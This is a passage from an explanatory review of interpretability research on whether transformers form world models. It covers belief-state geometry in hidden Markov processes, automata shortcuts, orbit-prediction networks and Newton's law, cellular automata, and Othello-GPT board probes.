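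(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92,

whereas a "b" would have lowered it to about 0.42.

The belief state is this probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. To update it in general, write the belief as a row vector η. Let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits the symbol x. After x, the new belief is

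η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand, which was 0.644 for the second "a".

Once you know the current hidden state, earlier symbols don't help you predict the future, so the belief state holds everything in the past that does. An optimal predictor sometimes has to distinguish belief states that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, because they give different probabilities for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. If the first two symbols are 01 or 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01, the next symbol must be the random bit, so the one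 after that will be 0. After 10, if the next symbol is 0, the one after that will be 1.

A recurrent network loses this difference unless it stores it in the vector it carries forward, but a transformer can look back at the earlier symbols at every step. Shai and colleagues therefore test whether a transformer represents the belief state instead of assuming that it does.

### A fractal in a triangle

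The main test used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the current hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance.

Suppose the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It emits its state's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. If the belief starts at the centre of the triangle, the symbol 0 moves it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A 1 then moves it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), while the same two symbols in the opposite order give about (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller triangle inside it, and the next symbol does the same to the result. After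 many symbols, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next Mess3 symbol, without ever giving it the hidden states. They then ran it on every possible input sequence and recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream at each position. For each input they also calculated the correct belief b, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c for which

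b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the vector of activations. The projected activations reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 input variables has a lot of freedom, so the result needed controls. The shape emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the input sequences still gave the right shape on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences kept the fractal but broke the link between each belief and its sequence, and the regression then put every point near the centre.

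These controls establish that the activations contain the belief, but Mess3 can't separate the belief from a simpler quantity. Let x be the probability of moving to each other state, α the probability of a state's own symbol and β that of each other symbol. The probabilities of the next three symbols are then

(1 − 3x)(α − β)η + a constant,

which is the same fractal shrunk towards the centre, to about 66% of its size with the numbers above. A network that represented only its next-symbol probabilities would pass the test too.

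The second process separates beliefs about the hidden state from predictions of the next symbol. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered the whole geometry only from the activations of all layers together. The last layer can lose distinctions that don't affect the prediction of the next symbol.

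A network can solve the task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that does this. Finding a linear representation in trained networks is therefore a result about what training produces.

### Updating every position at once

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one. A one-layer transformer can't do this because its attention heads read only the embeddings of the symbols, not the belief computed at the previous position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a transformer does with Mess3.

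It treats each symbol as if it were the only evidence, and adds up the resulting corrections. If π is the long-run distribution over the hidden states, attention computes

π + Σ_s [ Pr(current state | symbol at position s) − π ].

Older symbols are less useful for estimating the current hidden state, because the state has had time to change. In Mess3, each step multiplies a symbol's correction to this estimate by 1 − 3x. The trained head's attention weights fell at this rate with distance, almost regardless of the symbols at those positions. The vectors the head added for the three symbols pointed towards the three corners of a triangle.

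The two-state process shows what this method gets wrong. Its factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an "a" in the latest position adds 0.30 to the probability of state A, and an "a" one position earlier adds 0.24. A "b" in either position subtracts the same amount.

| Letters so far | Correct belief in A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| b, a | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| a, b | 0.42 | 0.44 |
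| a, a | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| a, a, a | 0.95 | 1.23 |

When the letters agree, the sum counts overlapping evidence twice and can exceed 1. Piotrowski and colleagues found the corresponding distortion in their transformers. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one, and the MLP then stretched and compressed it into nearly the right shape. They don't have an exact account of what the MLP does, and their formula for the fractal after attention fits less well when α is below 0.2 or above 0.6.

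Their account also predicts when a single head will fail. If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.45, the process leaves its state nine times out of ten, so a symbol is evidence for its own state now, evidence against that state one step later, and weak evidence for it after two steps. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this alternation. Transformers with one head did predict worse in this range and had an incomplete belief geometry. In transformers with two heads, the heads added vectors that pointed in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern. This is better evidence for the account than a good fit, because the researchers derived the need for a second head from the process's transition probabilities.

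A network can often predict well from recent symbols alone. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* that a fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict with an average error below ε, as long as the symbols are informative enough about the states. This number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. They also trained a 16-layer transformer, which is not small, on data from a mixture of hidden Markov models. Its lower layers relied mainly on nearby symbols, and probes could identify the hidden state at an earlier layer than they could identify which hidden Markov model had produced the sequence.

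### Do the beliefs become exact with more training?

Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used. The "scale" in the title refers to the number of training steps. The gap between a network's loss and the best possible loss shrank roughly as a power law in the number of steps, and so did the error of a linear probe for the correct belief.

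In one further run of 100 million steps, the probe error eventually stopped falling, rose again and began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network approaches an approximation it can express and passes close to the exact beliefs on the way. In his simple model of this, the activations γ(n) after n steps approach a limit that differs from the exact beliefs by a small vector δ. The squared error measured against the exact beliefs falls at first, may dip below the squared length of δ, and finally settles at that value.

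He worked out this model after seeing the error start to rise. It correctly predicted that the error would level off, but its fitted curve does not match the measured one. The evidence for the dip comes from a single network. Beliefs and predictions improved together, but that correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Several hidden processes at once

A belief about several processes can have many dimensions. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them has 242 free dimensions. If the processes are independent, five separate beliefs with two dimensions each contain the same information in only 10 dimensions.

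*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on data from five such processes, three of them versions of Mess3. Each symbol in the data, one of 432 possible, combined the five processes' outputs at that step, and nothing marked it as composite. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. By this measure, separate beliefs about the five processes would need 10 dimensions and a joint belief would need 135. The network also represented the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks, with more than enough dimensions for the joint belief, behaved similarly.

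The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. This links the five beliefs, because a random symbol gives no information about any of the processes and an observer can't tell which symbols are random. Separate beliefs are then no longer enough for optimal prediction. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, at every noise level. Those trained with a lot of noise later used more dimensions. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards dividing the data into independent parts. A low number of dimensions is weak evidence by itself, though, because even in the run without noise the number first fell below what five separate beliefs require.

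The parts can also influence one another. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) used pairs of simulated agents, each a hidden Markov model whose probabilities depend on the symbol it receives from its partner. An observer who sees both agents' outputs knows what each agent received, and so can keep a separate belief about each without losing information. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992. With three to five agents in a ring, the number of dimensions in the transformer's representation was also within one of the number that separate beliefs require.

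Hiding one agent's outputs gives the network less information but makes the problem harder to represent. The observer no longer knows what the visible agent is responding to, so uncertainty about one agent becomes tied to uncertainty about the other. In an experiment with two five-state agents, the optimal beliefs needed 8 dimensions for 95% of their variance when both outputs were visible, and 18 to 22 when one was hidden. The transformers' activations needed 16 on average when both were visible, and 27 or 28 when one was hidden. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons, though in one it was only two dimensions.

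### Hidden states without uncertainty

In an automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. If you know the starting state, the belief state is therefore always a single state. Tracking it is difficult because a sequence of 100 symbols requires 100 updates, one after another, and most transformers have far fewer layers.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed how to avoid this. Imagine a corridor of four cells with a wall at each end, where the symbols are "left" and "right". Each symbol is a function from cells to cells, and two functions combine into a third:

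| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "left" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After "left", then "right" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A network can therefore merge symbols in pairs, so 100 symbols take seven rounds. The permutation-tracking transformers of Li and colleagues merge shuffles this way. Each intermediate result is a whole row of this table, not a single cell.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton like this with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. A fixed number of layers is enough for a large class that they call solvable, because these automata break down into counters and memory cells. Automata that can produce all permutations of five objects are outside this class, and a fixed number of layers is not enough for them unless two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. Corridors have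 an especially short solution, in which the network finds the last contact with a wall and counts the moves since then. One trained network had attention heads that picked out the wall contacts.

In one study, researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. Training was unstable, but the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate for every automaton. In these runs the labels gave the state after every symbol, so the state was hidden only at test time. On five tasks where the labels gave only partial information, such as whether the position was next to a wall, the best accuracy was still at least 99.6%. But when the labels revealed the state at only a few positions, transformers could fail where LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, did not.

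The shortcuts were also fragile. On parity, accuracy dropped when the strings were longer or had an unusual number of 1s, as it did for the counting program trimmed to its training data. LSTMs remained perfectly accurate. Transformers could match the LSTMs if they wrote out intermediate states and attended mainly to recent ones. The networks that used shortcuts can represent the correct state on ordinary inputs and still lack the rule that updates it.

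### Two ways to track a permutation

Transformers trained on the same automaton can learn different procedures. Some of the transformers that Li and colleagues trained used only pairing, while others first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd. Most of these networks were versions of the language models Pythia and GPT-2, and many were already pretrained on ordinary text.

To tell the two procedures apart, the researchers changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In the pairing networks, recovering the answer required restoring more positions in deeper layers, because each round of pairing spreads information further. In the other networks, restoring a medium number of positions brought back part of the answer but not whether the number of swaps was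 even or odd. Consistent with this, probes could detect even or odd from an early layer of these networks, but only from the last layer of the pairing networks, or not at all.

Networks with the even-or-odd step usually generalised less well to longer sequences. Once they had begun to get the full arrangement wrong on these sequences, they could still correctly identify it as even or odd. During training, they mastered even or odd before the full arrangement, while the pairing networks improved on both together.

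Changing only the order of the training examples could change which procedure a network learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn simple pairing if they had been pretrained on text and the even-or-odd step if they started from random weights. Pretrained Pythia models also learned to use that step if they were first trained to predict only even or odd. Li and colleagues caution that the signs they tested for are necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a given procedure.

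### Different processes, identical data

A sequence of fair coin tosses can come from a process with no hidden variables, or from one with a hidden bit that flips with probability 1/2 at each step and emits a 1 when it flips and a 0 when it doesn't. Anyone who knows the bit's starting value can track it from the parity of the symbols. But knowing the bit doesn't help predict later symbols, so training a network to predict the next symbol doesn't favor representing it.

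Other differences between generators leave no trace even in principle. Take the two-state process and split state A into A₁ and A₂. Whenever the process is in A, let it be in A₁ with probability 0.3 and in A₂ with probability 0.7, and let both behave exactly as A did. The symbols have the same probabilities as before. If the old belief in A was p, the new belief is

(0.3p, 0.7p, 1 − p),

which is a linear function of p. A linear probe that can read the old belief can therefore read the new one equally well. A researcher who had assumed the three-state generator would find its beliefs in the network, although the data came from two states.

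As Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024, infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. The data do determine the predictive state, which is the most a network can recover. Two histories have the same predictive state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal generator, one with no superfluous states. In Mess3, different beliefs always lead to different predictions, so it is easy to miss the distinction between beliefs about the hidden states and predictive states. The regression found a triangle with the three hidden states at its corners because the researchers had supplied those states as the target.

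Ehrlich and colleagues proved that two agents in a feedback loop can produce any joint process of two symbol streams. Finding that a network has a separate belief about each agent therefore shows that the network uses a two-part description of the data, but not that two agents produced the data. Such a description is useful when the parts are much simpler than the whole.

### Does the prediction depend on the belief?

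Probes can score well even on untrained networks. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' loops, a linear probe recovered both agents' beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before training. The sequences had only eight symbols, and a belief depends heavily on the most recent ones, which even random weights pass on. Training raised the R² to at least 0.998. A high R² after training therefore has to be compared with the R² before training, not with zero.

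They therefore tested whether the network uses the beliefs. First they fitted the activations h as a linear function of both agents' beliefs,

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂.

To change the first agent's belief from b₁ to b₁′, they added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the activations. If the network uses separate beliefs, its prediction should become the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief about the first agent and the old belief about the second. They measured how much of the distance to this target the edit covered:

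1 − D_KL(edited prediction ‖ target) / D_KL(original prediction ‖ target).

For a Mess3 agent paired with a simple two-state agent, the edits covered about 98%. Half-size edits produced predictions close to those for a belief halfway between the old and the new, which makes it unlikely that the network only stored a separate prediction for each belief that came up in training.

Editing the activations along the directions that a probe reads from sometimes had little effect on the output, so the researchers fitted the activations to the beliefs instead of fitting the beliefs to the activations. The method also failed in loops with a different two-state agent, one that emits a 1 only when it returns to its starting state. In these loops, three of the four kinds of edit moved the prediction between 69% and 90% of the way to the target, and the fourth moved it further away. Overlap between the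 two agents' directions doesn't explain the failures, and the researchers don't know what does.

Even the successful edits test only the last step of the computation. Ehrlich and colleagues edited the activations after the final layer, where only a normalisation and the unembedding remain. No later position reads those activations, so the edits show that the prediction depends on the belief, but not how the network updates the belief when another symbol arrives. Testing that would require changing a belief at an earlier layer and checking whether the beliefs at later positions change as predicted by Bayes' rule or by the sum of separate corrections.

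## Can a network predict trajectories without representing the law behind them?

Unlike the hidden processes of the previous section, a planet's motion involves no chance. Its position and velocity, together with the mass of its star, determine its future path. Astronomers could predict the planets' motion before anyone could explain it. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus (one of two fixed points inside the curve), and Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits and asked whether it had also found Newton's law.

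Their network has 109 million parameters, so it is not small, and they trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little in a week, so repeating the last position is a fair guess, but the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

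### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (continued its training on a small new dataset) and studied how it extrapolated, without examining its internals. Many functions fit a small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. If a network has organised orbits by their physical state, then after fine-tuning on a new function of that state, it should produce similar outputs for similar states.

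The simplest version of the test uses a corridor like the one in the previous section, with five cells and the moves "left", "right" and "stay". The researchers gave each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, each a series of moves with the label of the cell where it ends. They did this for 100 random labellings D. Let m_D(x) be the fine-tuned network's prediction for a new series of moves x, and φ(x) the cell where x ends. The probe has two scores:

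- respecting state: Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) ] when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- distinguishing state: Pr[ m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) ] when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Before fine-tuning, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68, against 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM. The transformer was more likely to confuse two cells when they allow the same moves, as the three middle cells do. A network can predict a legal next move without distinguishing those cells.

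The state of an orbit is continuous, so there the probe compares distances:

1. Describe each point of an orbit by six numbers, which give the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. Choose a random linear function of these numbers.
2. Compute the function at one random point in each of 100 orbits, and fine-tune a copy of the network on the results.
3. Repeat this with 100 functions, and run all 100 copies on the same new orbits.
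4. Fit a simple model, the "oracle", to the same data, but give it the true state as input.
5. For each pair of new inputs, compare how far apart the copies' predictions are with how far apart the oracle's are.

In symbols, the similarity of two inputs is

I(x, x′) = −E_D[ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ].

If the network extrapolates from the physical state, a plot of its similarities against the oracle's should follow the diagonal. The measured curve was far from the diagonal. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

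This is evidence about what the network learns easily. A network could contain the state in a form that takes more than 100 examples to exploit. Still, among the networks the researchers tested that were trained on the board game Othello, those with better probe scores also tended to learn other functions of the board more accurately.

### Five formulas for gravity

The second test asked for a particular function of the state, the gravitational force between planet and star:

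F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on our own solar system with 1% of the true forces as labels, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to summarise its predictions on other systems. Five samples of these predictions gave five formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When a simple model that received the true states made the predictions, the search found Newton's formula all five times.

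Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one set of test systems, and when no short formula fits, a search can easily return a different poorly fitting formula each time. So the five formulas are good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but weaker evidence that the network switches between several laws.

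The force is also hard to predict from positions alone, because it is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. To help, the researchers included two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, with positions measured from the centre of mass. In that set-up, the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the two distances from the centre, and their sum from the size and period of the orbit. The network still did badly on the probe, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so missing information about the masses can't fully explain the failure.

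### Seven thousand unordered places

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis, from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, into 7,000 bins. The network treats each bin as a separate symbol with its own vector, which starts out random. At first, bin 3,500 is no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so the network has to learn from examples that the bins lie along a line.

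The network learned only a rough map of positions. Liu and colleagues searched the published network's embedding for the direction that best matches each true coordinate, and the match had an R² of about 0.86 on both axes. A circular orbit read off this way becomes four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, and a network can't compute distances accurately from such a map. But the network predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999, which it couldn't do from this map alone, so later layers probably recover much of what a linear reading of the embedding misses. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form.

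To see what a better map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with V bins and D training symbols. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the embedding vectors longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

A network can also take the coordinates as plain numbers, so that it has no map to learn. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to errors that build up when a network forecasts from its own predictions. With plain numbers, a small error can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away, whereas bins restrict every prediction to a fixed set of places. Liu and colleagues addressed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the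 correct next position as the target. Plain numbers then beat bins at every dataset size when the amount of noise was well chosen, though without noise they could lose to bins on the largest datasets.

### A hundred positions or two

For these experiments, Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a fixed sun. What the network represented depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use. Good coordinates and noisy training did not by themselves produce a precise representation of the force. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes.

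| What the probe reads | Context of 100 positions | Context of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| The ellipse: the lengths of its axes, and a vector that gives its direction and elongation | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| The force: its size and its two components | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve. They call the second network Newtonian.

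Two positions are enough because Newton's law is a second-order equation. It gives the acceleration, which is the rate of change of the velocity, which is itself the rate of change of the position. Anyone who knows the law needs only a position and a velocity to start from, and two successive positions supply both. If r(t) is the position and Δ a short time step,

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ²a(t), with a(t) = −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

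where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the sun's pull. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δ = 0.2 as in the simulations. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate. The result is (0.980, 0.199), which is right to three decimals.

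The formula also suggests why the Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts. If both known positions have independent errors of size σ, the error in 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) is √5·σ, more than twice as large, and the prediction becomes an input for the next step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise, and if the ellipse is slightly wrong, the forecast still stays on a closed curve near the true one.

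The sun has the same mass in every simulated orbit, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. A probe can partly recover the force from that position alone, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is more informative than either number.

Liu and colleagues used only probes. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) also reports interventions, for an even simpler system, a weight on a spring. Probes detected traces of three numerical methods in the trained transformers, so probing alone could not show which one the networks use. The experimenters then replaced hidden states with values derived from each method. The replacements worked best, by an order of magnitude, for the method that multiplies the current position and velocity by a matrix to get the next ones. Even for this method, only 18 of the 25 altered networks did better than guessing.

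Liu and colleagues describe Vafa and colleagues' finding as a failure of the network's internal representations to encode gravity. But Vafa and colleagues tested what the network learns from a few new labels. A network could fail that test and pass a test of its internal representations, or the reverse.

### What "the true dynamics" means for one planet

Newton's law implies that a single planet moves in an exact ellipse, and one can derive an inverse-square force from Kepler's rules for the shape and timing of orbits. Both descriptions are therefore true of every orbit in the training data, and no observation of a lone planet could favour one over the other.

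Even the computer code doesn't settle the matter. Liu and colleagues integrated the force step by step, but Vafa and colleagues computed their orbits from Kepler's equation. It uses a quantity τ that grows steadily from 0 to 2π over each orbit:

τ = E − e sin E, x = a(cos E − e), y = b sin E.

Here a and b are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes, e is its elongation, and E is an auxiliary angle. For each moment, the program solves the first equation for E and uses it to compute the position. These formulas don't include the force. If "data-generating process" means the procedure that produced the numbers, then a network that tracks ellipses has recovered it, and one that computes forces has found an equivalent procedure.

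The descriptions part ways outside the training data. If a second heavy body attracts the planet, its path is no longer an ellipse. The force method needs only one more term of the same form:

a = −GM₁(r − R₁)/|r − R₁|³ − GM₂(r − R₂)/|r − R₂|³,

where R₁ and R₂ are the positions of the two bodies. The ellipse method has no such extension. One could let the ellipse change shape as the planet moves, but would need the forces to work out how. Ziming Liu makes a similar point in a commentary on the work. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that several world models can fit equally well when a network has only one task, and that fitting curves fails for chaotic motion. He suggests training on more varied tasks as one way to favour Newton's version.

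The network with a context of two has not learned the general law either. Its training data had only one sun, always in the same place and with the same mass. At most it has learned how strongly that sun pulls at each point, and it has no input for a second body. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would work in situations unlike its training data, but their experiments cover only single planets.

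The published version of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that simple, general assumptions can lead a transformer to the correct model without containing much knowledge of the law. But a context length of two builds in an important fact about the law, that it is second-order. Someone who didn't know this and chose the context length by forecasting error would have picked the long context and got a network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues point out that they could find the force only because they knew to probe for it, and that the network doesn't output an equation.

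### Adding physics to the training

Other researchers have built much more physics into their networks. Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), whose network had Newton's laws of motion built in and did recover the law of gravity from orbits. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that have the equations of mechanics built in and learn only the interaction. After the networks were trained on simulated three-body trajectories, symbolic regression recovered the right form of the interaction in two of four searches.

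In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added smaller amounts of physics to transformers that still predict positions as bins. They trained each version on 100,000 single-planet systems, then gave it 32 positions from each new system and had it predict the next 128. The errors are in squared Earth–sun distances, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Mean squared error |
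|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 |
| Plain, also trained to report angular momentum | 0.14 |
| Positions relative to the star | 0.20 |
| Relative positions, plus a component that works with distances and relative motions | 0.06 |

Further controls weaken the evidence that training on angular momentum improved the forecasts because angular momentum is conserved along an orbit. One bad run accounts for most of the average error of the version trained without angular momentum, and the median errors over five runs were 0.18 without it and 0.13 with it. Training the network to report a quantity that is not conserved gave a lower error than angular momentum in two of the five runs. In another experiment, where both versions also received velocities and masses, training on angular momentum lowered the average forecasting error by 40%, but the forecast orbits conserved angular momentum much less well.

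The network that forecast orbits more accurately also did not represent the forces better. Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes for acceleration to two of the networks in the table without changing the networks' weights. The probes' error was 0.987 for the network with relative positions and 0.988 for the one with the extra component, on a scale where always answering "zero" scores 1. Yet the second network's error in forecasting orbits was less than a third of the first's.

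They also tested what happens when a second planet joins the system but exerts no force. The first planet's true path stays the same, whether described with forces or with an ellipse. Yet with relative positions, the error for this planet rose from 0.66 to 5.0, about the same as repeating the last known position. With the extra component, the error rose from 0.62 to almost 12,800. The training data contained no systems with two planets. Running the networks separately on each star–planet pair solved the problem, but only because the researchers already knew that the planets don't interact.

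Physics helped more reliably when it was used to generate the forecast directly. In a separate experiment, networks saw two images of a swinging pendulum and forecast 400 steps. A network that repeatedly predicted features of the next image had an average angle error of 0.88 radians. Christou and colleagues replaced this step with a component that predicts acceleration and integrates it over time, which cut the error to 0.25. Deriving the acceleration from a learned energy function reduced the error only a little further, to 0.21, so most of the gain came from integrating acceleration over time. When the researchers made the rod 50% longer without showing this in the images, both versions had an error of 0.99, which suggests they had learned the motion of one particular pendulum.

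### Worlds without a shortcut

Kepler's equation gives a planet's position in a hundred years without computing the years in between, but in a cellular automaton there is often no known way to skip the intermediate steps. The automaton is a grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 possible situations, so a rule is a table with 18 entries. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such rules, of which the best known is Conway's Game of Life.

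In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) gave networks eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid whose opposite edges join, and had them predict the next eight. In the main test, the rule was new to the network, but the observed frames contained an example of every situation it would need. A forecast counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. A standard convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring cells, got 96.3% of the cells right but only 18.9% of the forecasts. If errors at that rate were independent, practically every forecast would contain at least one, so the errors must cluster in some of the forecasts.

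They traced the failures to three causes, one of which is spatial. A transformer reads the grid as a list, row by row, and many transformers encode only how far apart two entries are in that list. A cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is normally 65 entries back, but for a cell in the first column, that neighbour is at the other end of the row, 57 entries back. A small transformer with this encoding completed 39.1% of Game of Life forecasts, even though it had trained on that rule. Of its errors, 95% were in the 28 border cells. Encoding rows and columns separately raised the score to 100%.

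To forecast under new rules, the network must also connect each past situation with what followed one frame later. A two-layer transformer completed 25.8% of these forecasts, and 99.9% when Guo and Liu attached each cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame to that cell. Making the network bigger did not work as well, as three training runs of an eight-layer transformer reached 4%, 85% and 69%. The first run made no use of the observed examples.

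The third cause is the order of computation. A diffusion model starts from noise and refines all the future frames together. One such model completed 42.2% of Game of Life forecasts this way, and 99.9% when the same weights finished each frame before starting the next. For billiard balls the order hardly mattered (99.2% against 100%). A ball's position and velocity determine where it will be several frames later, so the network can compute that position without first computing the frames in between, as one can for a planet with Kepler's equation.

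A network can forecast perfectly without assembling the rule. Guo and Liu built one transformer that looks up an earlier example of the current situation and copies what followed. It has 2,625 parameters and completed every forecast on new rules. They also built a convolutional network that counts the outcomes of each situation in a table, much like the rule itself, and it completed 99.7%. When they withheld a needed situation from the observed frames, a network could work out the answer only from a regularity in the rules, which give black and white cells opposite outcomes for certain numbers of black neighbours. The convolutional network completed 98.8% of these forecasts and the transformer 42.2%. Guo and Liu raised the transformer's score to 99.5% by letting it make four lookups in a row and giving the rare cases more weight in training.

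## Do illegal moves show that a network lacks a map of its world?

A move in a board game is either legal or illegal, and so is a turn at a street corner, so researchers can test what a network has learned about the game or the streets by counting the moves that break the rules. They can also look inside the network for a representation of the board or street map. For one network trained on taxi routes, these two approaches have led to opposite conclusions.

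### A board recovered from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, and the discs in between then change colour. For example, if a row reads empty, white, white, black, Black may play on the empty square, and both white discs turn black.

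In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was a list of squares such as E3 and D6, without the board, the colours or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorised games as the explanation, the researchers trained another network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

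They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, compared with roughly 27% when the network had random weights. With small MLPs as probes, the error fell to 1.7%, but it stayed near 26% for the random network.

To test whether the network uses this board, they changed one disc on it by adjusting the activations from the fourth layer onwards until the probe reported the new board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on that board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, against 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06 against 2.59. A network that had only memorised which moves follow which could hardly have made these predictions.

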